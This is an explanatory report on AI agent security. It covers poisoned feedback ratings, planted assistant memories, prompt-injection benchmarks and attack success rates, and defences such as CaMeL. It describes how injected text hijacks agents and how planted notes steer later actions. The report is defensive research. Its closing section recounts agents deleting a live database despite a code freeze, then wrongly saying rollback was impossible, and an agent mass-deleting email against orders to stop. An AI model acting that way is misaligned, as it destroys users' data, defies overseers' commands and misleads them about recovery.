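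Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. In the two-way test on financial news, 100 poisoned ratings had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 honest ones. Limiting each user to 1% of the ratings would have allowed all 100 poisoned ratings, since 100 out of 10,100 is just under 1%. A fixed limit per account would be better, because a limit of five ratings, for example, would force the attacker to use 20 accounts. Grouping near-identical prompts and counting each group once would make extra accounts less useful, though Hillel and colleagues did not test any defence.

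They also used only small open models, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot see. The choice of training method seems to matter too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the paper reports 11% for the two-way choice and 5% for open questions. This looks much weaker than the result with KTO, although the researchers call the two comparable.

A release gate could easily miss such an attack. Even when the researchers put false claims directly into the training data, the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Testers can check for flattery once they know about it, but they cannot list every false claim that someone might plant. Rolling back the model removes the effect for everyone, but the developer still has to remove the poisoned ratings from the data before training again.

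### How an assistant stores and recalls notes

Memory can change an assistant's behaviour without any training. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to save a note. In products such as ChatGPT, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation. In others, such as the open-source system Mem0, a separate program reads the exchange and selects what to keep.

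When a later conversation begins, the harness chooses which notes to put into the context window. It may search for those whose embeddings are closest to the user's message, as a RAG system does with passages. It may instead use another model to pick the relevant ones, or include them all.

Closing a conversation clears the context window but not this store. The harness also tends to drop a planted note's origin when saving it. It may save a sentence from a web page as "the user prefers this supplier", which then appears in the next conversation among preferences the user actually expressed. If the office agent saves the account number from the altered price list, deleting the list will not help, because the agent can still use the saved number for next month's payment.

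### Companies that asked to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) documented attempts to influence AI assistants' memories for advertising. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant for this purpose. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, rather than criminals, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software made the links easy to create.

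The prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message containing the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks for a recommendation and has forgotten the button. Microsoft adds that trust in a website could extend to its comment section, where strangers can plant text.

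The figure of 50 is the number of attempts, and the report doesn't include how many succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. The report is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies try to plant notes, but weak evidence of how many users have a planted note.

As with text pasted from a website, the planted request arrives in the user's own message. A harness could guard against this by recording that the text came from a link and refusing to save anything based on it unless the user confirms.

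### From a planted note to a changed action

A planted note has an effect only if the system saves it, recalls it and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps separately, using 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. An automated search had produced a reusable wrapper that led models to save whatever note the attacker put in it. The table shows results for notes about the user's preferences or beliefs, with models that control their own memory. Recall and use were measured on later questions about a related subject.

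| Model | Saved | Recalled, if saved | Used, if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |

Multiplying across a row gives a rough overall rate. For Claude, this is 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69, or about 40%. The researchers' own combined rates ranged from 41% to 74% across the six models. For notes meant to change what an agent does with its tools, the range was 3% to 66%, and Claude saved only 6.5% of such notes.

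The subject of the later conversation mattered a great deal. On unrelated subjects, the system recalled 3 to 8% of the notes about preferences and beliefs, and models used at most 6% of the notes they were shown. An attacker therefore does best with a note that will seem relevant to the conversation they want to influence, such as one naming a preferred supplier for a user who will be buying something.

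Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, the result confirms that the flaw exists in real products but doesn't show that 96% of new attempts would succeed.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that planted memories changed the answers of ten undefended agents in 55 to 67% of cases, and did so more often when they came from a tool result or another agent than when they came from the user. This supports treating memories differently according to their source.

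### Memories already in use

Many early tests began with an empty memory, so the agent had no existing notes to use instead of a planted one. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, showed how much this can affect the results. Their agent answered questions about medical records, and all the hospital's staff shared its memory, so one user could plant a note that would mislead another. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data in place of another's.

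The attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B when the memory was empty. The rates fell to about 7% and 0% when the memory already held six genuine notes, two of them about the same patient. The genuine entries crowded out the false ones, as in the fuller document collections. But this was a small study of older models, with one pair of patients and a crude search that compared spelling.

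A larger test found a similar fall in the effect on each task. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted one piece of text in a tool result and did not intervene again. They compared five memory systems, and in one set of tests they first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks that recalled planted text | Later tasks that served the attacker | Runs affected at least once |
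|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 44% | 5.3% | 45% |
| A-MEM | 38% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Mem0 | 19% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Letta | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 5% | 1.5% | 13% |

The last two columns describe the same attacks. An average run had more than 20 tasks, so a note that rarely works still gets many chances, and an attacker who wants one payment needs only one success. The ranking of the systems is less stable. Without the earlier conversations, Letta's planted notes kept affecting about 15% of tasks even after 30 sessions, probably because Letta keeps some notes permanently in the context window. With the earlier conversations, the planted text seldom got into that part of memory.

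Other tests with existing memories found much higher rates. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) started from the memories of a five-day working week. Attackers planted notes in 98% of attempts, and about 60% were activated when the researchers sent a request chosen to trigger them. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested notes that stay dormant until the user mentions a subject such as tax or health, then make an email assistant send the details to the attacker. After 100 ordinary sessions, the best attacks still succeeded up to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

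The difference probably comes largely from what each team counted. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the note. The other two tests used a request on the subject meant to trigger the note. Das and colleagues also gave their attacker knowledge of the memory system and up to 40 rounds to refine each email. A full memory seems to protect people well against a careless advertiser, but much less against someone who knows what the victim will eventually ask.

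### How fast each supervisor has to work

A thumbs-up has no effect on other users until the developer trains and releases a new model, so the developer has time to filter ratings and test the model first. A saved note can affect the next conversation, perhaps a minute later, so a supervisor has to check it before the harness stores it or before the model reads it again.

| Loop | Control | When it acts | What can get past it |
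|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Limit on each user's influence | Before training | Many accounts working together |
| Ratings | Release gate | Before the public uses the model | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Ratings | Rollback | After release, in about a day for GPT-4o | Bad ratings left in the training data |
| Memory | Approval | Before saving | A false note that looks reasonable |
| Memory | Source label | At saving and at each recall | Text that arrives in the user's message |
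| Memory | Expiry | After a set period | Notes used before then |
| Memory | Deletion | As soon as someone finds the note | Copies, and actions already taken |

A planted note is harder to discover than GPT-4o's bad behavior, which affected everyone at once and which OpenAI noticed within two days. The note affects one person, who may see nothing odd in a recommendation, and no provider would notice it in overall statistics. Months may pass before anyone looks for the note, although deleting it takes seconds.

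Deleting a planted note may not remove its instruction, because when an agent follows the note, the harness may save a record of what the agent did, and that record can repeat the instruction. In the basic test by Yang and colleagues, with one kind of task and no earlier conversations, about 40% of the sessions in which A-MEM recalled planted text included such a copy. Copies can also outlast an expiry limit if each one gets a new date. To prevent this, the harness would have to link every note to the material it came from, give each copy the original's date, and delete the original and all its copies together.

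Source labels work poorly if the model has to enforce them. Pulipaka and colleagues put outside text inside tags and told each model not to form memories from it. GPT-5.5 then saved 4.6% of notes about preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%, but GPT-5.4 still saved 70% and DeepSeek 79%. An optimised warning reduced Kimi's rate to 6%, but the attacker adapted to the warning and raised the rate to 65%. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also found that warnings, filters and tags reduce the problem but do not end it.

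The harness can enforce a label more reliably than the model can. It can store the source beside each note and block notes from outside material from supplying a payment account or an email address, whatever the model proposes. Das and colleagues tested four memory defences, which reduced attack success to between 0 and 5% in most set-ups. The strictest reached 0% in all of them. The resulting loss of usefulness varied widely and could be prohibitive for some tasks.

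Automatic trust scores have a similar drawback. Sunil and colleagues proposed scoring each note and lowering the score as the note ages, but found that a strict threshold could reject every note while a loose one missed subtle attacks. Age is also an unreliable sign that a note is false, since a note about a user's allergy may be the oldest in the store and the most important to keep.

### Will anyone read the notes?

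A supervisor can require approval before a note is saved. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a separate memory program may run after the assistant has read the hostile text, too late for defences that operate inside the assistant during the conversation. The supervisor can still hold the program's proposed notes for approval before they reach the store.

The more serious objection is that users will not review the notes an assistant saves. There may be many, nearly all of them harmless and dull, so people may approve them unread, as they may with email drafts. Microsoft tells Copilot users where to view and delete saved memories, but says in the same report that people who suspected a problem would not know how to check. Das and colleagues point out that certain memory stores leave no trace that a user can inspect. Even a careful reader may approve a malicious note if it names a plausible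 supplier.

One option is to ask users for confirmation less often. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proposal from the security firm Forcepoint to score each new note for risk, then reject it, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. The assistant could save a note about someone's preferred writing style without asking, but not a new support contact or payment instruction. This reduces the number of requests, but attackers will try to lower the risk scores of their notes. In Forcepoint's demonstration, a planted travel provider reached an assistant's memory, which shows that the attack is possible but not how well the scoring works.

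The request also has to give the user information that helps them decide. "Save this supplier's account number?" encourages the user to agree, whereas a message that the number came from an emailed price list and differs from the supplier record gives them a reason to stop. Payments need no such request if the harness takes account numbers only from the supplier record, not from memory.

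## A tool-using agent that reads hostile text: AgentDojo and CaMeL

A planted note may have no effect for weeks, until a relevant conversation occurs, but an agent with tools can read a planted instruction and carry it out within a single request. The user may see only a normal-looking reply.

### What tools add to the attack surface

The harness puts a description of every available tool into the context window, so whoever writes a description writes part of the model's input. When the model calls a tool, it supplies arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, which it may copy from text that a stranger wrote. The tool's result comes back as an observation and can contain more of the stranger's text.

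The call also runs with somebody's credentials, usually the user's. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo, which found that consumers had given agents access to their email (36%), web browsers (33%) and financial accounts (20%). An agent that operates a browser is particularly exposed. Anthropic points out that an attacker who gains influence over it can exploit its ability to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

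An attacker can sometimes use the agent's credentials without planting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but its code never checked that a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The fault was in the harness, so training the model to distrust web pages would not help.

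### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for agents that read hostile text while working. It has four simulated workplaces filled with invented emails, files, bank records and bookings. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and attacker tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same workplace.

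| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each pair, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent must look to finish the user's task, such as an incoming email. After the run, a program checks the workplace to see whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

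The program produces separate scores for usefulness and security. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly without doing anything the attacker wanted. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that stopped work whenever it read something odd would have a very low attack success rate, but it would also score poorly on both utility measures.

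In 2024, every model completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attacker. The most effective attack text told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against GPT-4o in about 46% of pairs of user and attacker tasks, and in 48% when it addressed both the user and the model by name. A wrong guess at either name reduced the rate to about 23%. In the Slack workplace, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. One of the hardest goals was to get the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one of the two but never both.

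More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models that obeyed the planted text often failed to carry out the attacker's task. Recent results don't fit this pattern, and the 2024 models are long out of date. The environment is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers through it.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

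The largest independent test is a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan and sponsored by several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from late 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts).

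The participants could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. The rates seem too low for that, because they average over every attempt, including those by beginners. When the researchers reran a selection of attacks that had beaten at least one model, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 2.5%, five times its average over all attempts. Skilled attackers can also practise on one model before attacking another. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against the other models.

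Successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026.

### What a 1% rate means over 100 attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests, against an attacker who combined several known techniques, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

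P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 69th, and reaches about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

As with jailbreaks, real attempts are not independent, so the measured risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares published results with the formula's predictions. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The rest come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (the safety document published with a new model), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

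| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% within 15 | – |
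| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% within 15 | – |

The rows come from different tests, so only the last four are directly comparable. The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but more than one in six attempts succeeded when it operated a screen. Extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts on the screen from 78.6% to 57.1%.

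An attacker who plants text may get little feedback for refining it, but can send the same text to many people. If 10,000 agents each read one planted email and 0.2% of attempts succeed, the attacker hijacks 20 agents on average. Agents running the same model have the same weaknesses, which makes the number hijacked vary more from text to text without lowering the average. Most texts might hijack no agents, and an occasional one might hijack hundreds.

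### Making the model resist

One response is to keep lowering these rates by training models to ignore planted instructions and adding detectors for them. The advantages are that the user can still ask the agent to read a stranger's email and act on it, and that an improved model protects every customer at once, including on tasks for which nobody has written a rule. The other response is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model and to limit the consequences. Meta's Rule of Two is a simple version of this.

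Recent results support the first position more than older ones did. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor. According to VentureBeat, detectors and other safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a programming environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own test.

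Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, because people will design future attacks after studying the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that attackers who adapted to the defence they faced beat 12 recently published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

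Developers try to anticipate such attackers by generating attacks automatically and training the model on the ones that work. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. He, Wang and colleagues ran two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested both copies with three kinds of attack new to both. The worst of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%.

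He and colleagues think the generators kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the larger collection contained more versions of those tricks but few new ones. Both generators have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it rewards differences in wording, which a generator can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The test was small. The two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The larger collection did worse in three of four set-ups, though in two of those three the margin was only one or two tasks. These results make "trained on thousands of attacks" a poor selling point, but they don't show that larger collections usually do harm.

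The researchers' own method rewards the generator for finding a new kind of trick. On the same 40 tasks, attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded at most 10% of the time against three models trained this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. Other forms of training made models much worse at ordinary tasks. One reduced Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 40% to 15%, possibly because the model had learned to stop working when it read anything that sounded like an order.

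### An alert that came after the code had run

A detector that recognises an attack is of little use if it acts too late. Salt Labs, a security research team, tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar reports that Manus identified a hidden instruction in an email as malicious and told the user. Salt Labs concluded from the agent's behaviour that it had already begun to follow the email when a security mechanism interrupted it.

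The team then disguised harmless code with an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on its server, apparently while decoding the email to display it, and warned the user afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw and says the attack no longer works.

The warning in the second test was accurate, but it came after the last chance to refuse. If the code had copied the mailbox to another server, the user would have been alerted only after the data had already been taken. An alert can still help someone change a password or find other victims, but counting it as a blocked attack overstates the protection.

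If the harness had recorded where the text came from, a supervisor placed before the code tool could have refused to run anything derived from an outsider's email, even if it could not decode the text.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the reading

In the most effective defence in the 2024 AgentDojo tests, the model chose the tools it would need before reading anything from outside, and the harness withheld the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, received a tool for reading mail but none for sending it. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. However, in 17% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's.

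CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, goes further by fixing the plan as well as the tools. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025, building on a 2023 suggestion by Willison that one model should plan and another should read. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, web pages or other outside text.
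2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, a second model reads that text. This model has no tools, and must return its answer in a form the plan specifies, such as a date or an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a label. The planning model never reads it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of all the arguments against a policy for that tool.

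Separating the two models stops planted text from adding a step to the plan, because the planner finishes before the system opens the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the design, explains that the separation alone does not stop an attacker from changing the data that goes into a correctly chosen call. The labels are meant to address this.

Each label records where a value came from (its sources, S) and who may read it (its readers, R). If the program combines two values x and y into a new value z, the natural rule is

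S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

The new value inherits the sources of both parts, and only people who were allowed to read both parts may read it. A paragraph that combines a public price with a confidential budget is therefore confidential. If the price came from a stranger's web page, the paragraph's label still includes that page as a source.

### One email task

Suppose an employee writes, "Send the March accounts to the address in the auditor's latest email." The planner's four-line program finds the auditor's latest email, has the reading model extract an address from it, opens the accounts file, and sends the file to that address.

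The file's label lists Lena and Omar of the finance team as its readers. The address came from the email. The employer's policy for the sending tool allows a file to go to anyone who may already read it, or to an address the user typed. Otherwise, the interpreter has to ask the user.

| What the latest email contains | What CaMeL does |
|---|---|
| A request to send the accounts to Omar | Sends them, since Omar may already read the file |
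| The auditor's real address | Asks the user |
| An attacker's address, in an email sent under the auditor's name | Asks the user |
| An order to forward every message about passwords | Forwards nothing, because the plan has no such step |

In the last row, the separation limits the reading model to returning an email address, even if the order completely deceives it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar task in a formal language and reaches the same result. The planted text cannot change the message's subject or body, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted.

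The interpreter treats the two middle rows identically. In both, a well-formed address comes from an email and belongs to someone who is not on the file's list of readers. The label shows that a stranger could have chosen the address, but not whether it is genuine. The user has to check that, and approving the address without checking will send the accounts to the attacker if it is the attacker's. The finance team can avoid this check by adding the auditor to the file's readers in advance, which amounts to keeping a supplier record for email.

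### Tasks solved and the cost of solving them

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the AgentDojo tasks under a strict policy that rejects any call whose arguments contain untrusted data. They give no rate for the same models without CaMeL, and the source they cite for the figure is an unrelated paper, so it is weak evidence of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Comparing it with the 66% ceiling from 2024 would be misleading because models had improved in the meantime. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, but gives no numbers.

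Tallam and Miller blame many of the failed tasks on the policy, which treats every untrusted value as equally dangerous. They propose a basic check before the agent reads public data, a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and stronger approval before it makes payments or sends email. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it on AgentDojo.

Using two models also takes more time and money. Tallam and Miller estimate that the design roughly doubles the number of model calls. If each call takes one or two seconds and the reading model processes ten emails one after another, the user waits 10 to 20 seconds. Ordinary software can extract a value from a form or spreadsheet without a model, and the harness can reuse the plan for a common request. Tallam and Miller, who work at SentinelAI, say that in internal tests such measures cut time and the amount of text processed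 by up to half.

### What CaMeL cannot stop

The most serious restriction is that the planner must know what to do before the agent reads any outside text. It can't plan a task like "Do what my manager asks in her latest email" without the contents of the email. Similarly, a programmer who asks an agent to install software expects it to follow the instructions that came with the software, which strangers wrote. AgentDojo has few such tasks, so its results may make designs like CaMeL look better than they are. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to change its plan while working and follow helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that ignores all outside instructions would do badly on these tasks even with a perfect security score.

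Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool, and a large organisation may connect hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller expect the rules to diverge and contradict one another unless one team maintains them. A mistake in a policy is dangerous because the interpreter will enforce the policy exactly as written.

False text can still pass through as data. Debenedetti and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel has written its listing to make the agent choose it. The plan runs as written, no forbidden call takes place, and the agent recommends the attacker's hotel. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not inspect the final reply, so a summary of a document can repeat a planted request to the reader. CaMeL would refuse to pay the account number in the printing firm's altered price list, but would repeat it to an employee who asked what the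 list contained.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which may include untrusted text pasted from a website. The planner needs descriptions of the available tools too, so a deceptive description could mislead it before the separation begins.

Information can leak without appearing in any argument to a tool call. Suppose a plan fetches a public web page once for every unpaid invoice. The address contains nothing secret, but the page's owner can count the requests and learn the number of invoices. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or combining the requests into one. They describe similar leaks through error messages and timing, which are harder to exploit and to prevent.

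### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, a Microsoft design introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data but lets the model plan one step at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that these labels record both how confidential a piece of data is and how far the system can trust it. In a simple agent with labels, a single untrusted email in the context window restricts every later tool call. FIDES avoids this by showing the model only results that would leave the context as trustworthy and as widely readable as before. The harness stores the other results in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them.

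If the model needs information from a hidden result, FIDES can let it query the variable and receive only an answer in a restricted form. If that answer can only be "yes" or "no", a stranger's email may still push the agent towards the wrong branch of a task, but it can't pass an instruction through the answer. This makes FIDES more flexible than a plan fixed in advance, but gives outside text a little more influence.

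*Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a developer wraps the agent's existing tools in software that checks every call against rules that list what the task needs. For the March accounts, the rules might allow one message with one named file attached. The developer can write general rules, and a language model can add narrower ones based on the user's request. This is easier to add to an existing agent than a new interpreter.

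Progent can also use a model to decide whether to update the rules based on the result of a tool call. An agent may need such an update when it discovers halfway through a task that it has to open another file. But if hostile text can influence the decision, it may lead the model to widen the agent's permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires that outside content never expand what a policy allows. A harness could meet this requirement by automatically applying updates that remove permissions and asking a person to approve updates that add them.

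### Where each position is stronger

The choice between resistance and limits depends on the task. An agent that must follow installation instructions from a stranger's website needs a model that can tell a useful step from a malicious one, because no rule written beforehand will list all the useful steps. Resistance is also the only protection against the hotel listing, since the attack there is a bad recommendation. Even CaMeL works better if its reading model is hard to fool, because the user then answers fewer questions about false addresses.

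Payments are different, because an attacker can profit from a very low success rate. If a hijacked agent would transfer £20,000 and 0.2% of attempts succeed, each planted email earns the attacker £40 on average and costs almost nothing to send. A developer who relied only on the agent's resistance might have to reduce the success rate by another factor of a thousand or more to make the attack unprofitable, and would have no practical way to measure a rate that low. Restricting payments to payees in a supplier record that the agent cannot edit removes the profit, and the developer does not need to estimate the rate.

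Both sides increasingly accept parts of the other's approach. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for designs that keep untrusted text from influencing decisions about what an agent does. Microsoft combines hardened instructions and detectors with FIDES, according to PYMNTS. The two sides still disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do because it performed well in tests. A 2% chance of failure within 15 attempts may be tolerable for an agent that sorts a calendar, since the user can correct a wrong entry, but it is hard to defend for an agent that can empty an account.

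## Harm without an attacker: agents that deleted live data

An agent can destroy its user's data without any attack. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live data while working for their users, and nobody has reported planted text in any of them. The users wrote within days about what happened, and in two cases the company whose service failed replied.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service in which customers describe an application and an AI agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) adds that he had told the agent not to change any code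 without permission. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that every version of this database was gone. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit's own quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

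Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production database, the one that serves real users. He called this "unacceptable". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit with recovering the data, whereas Lemkin wrote in his post only that the rollback worked.

The user and the company agree on the deletion, and there is good evidence for the recovery. The evidence for the freeze is Lemkin's account. The only evidence for why the agent deleted the data is its own explanation that it "panicked", which Tom's Hardware and SaaStr both repeat and SaaStr links to database queries that had returned nothing. A log could show whether the queries came back empty, but the agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, because a model asked why it deleted a database writes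 a plausible continuation of a conversation that already contains the accusation. SaaStr also writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent's statement about the rollback was wrong, but that does not establish that it intended to deceive.

### An instruction lost from a full inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, ran OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on her Mac mini. According to her posts of 23 February 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three messages ordering it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer and ended its processes. Fortune (2026) reported that she lost the entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to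 her emails* reports hundreds of emails. She may have been able to restore some of them, because one command on her screen referred to trashing the messages.

Yue blames compaction, in which the harness summarises the older part of a long conversation. She had tried the same task for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She believes the summary omitted her instruction, which is plausible but unconfirmed. When someone asked whether other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she said she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some.

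According to OpenClaw's documentation, compaction changes only what the model reads next, and the full conversation stays on disk. If Yue is right, her instruction was still on her computer while the agent was deleting her mail. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important notes before compaction, but this helps only if the model treats the instruction as important.

### How often summaries drop a rule

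*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent reviewed a mailbox after being told not to act until instructed. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context, and the researchers sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction survived in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that had lost the instruction (37%). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the final message, so they are not 100 independent trials.

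The effect extends beyond one model. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that would break it. No model broke its rule while the whole conversation was in view, but after compaction the models broke their rules 30% of the time. Chen required very short summaries, which made the problem worse. Violations rose by 6 percentage points for rules that models tend to follow from training anyway, and by 50 for rules specific to one organisation, a category that would include a freeze on a company's database.

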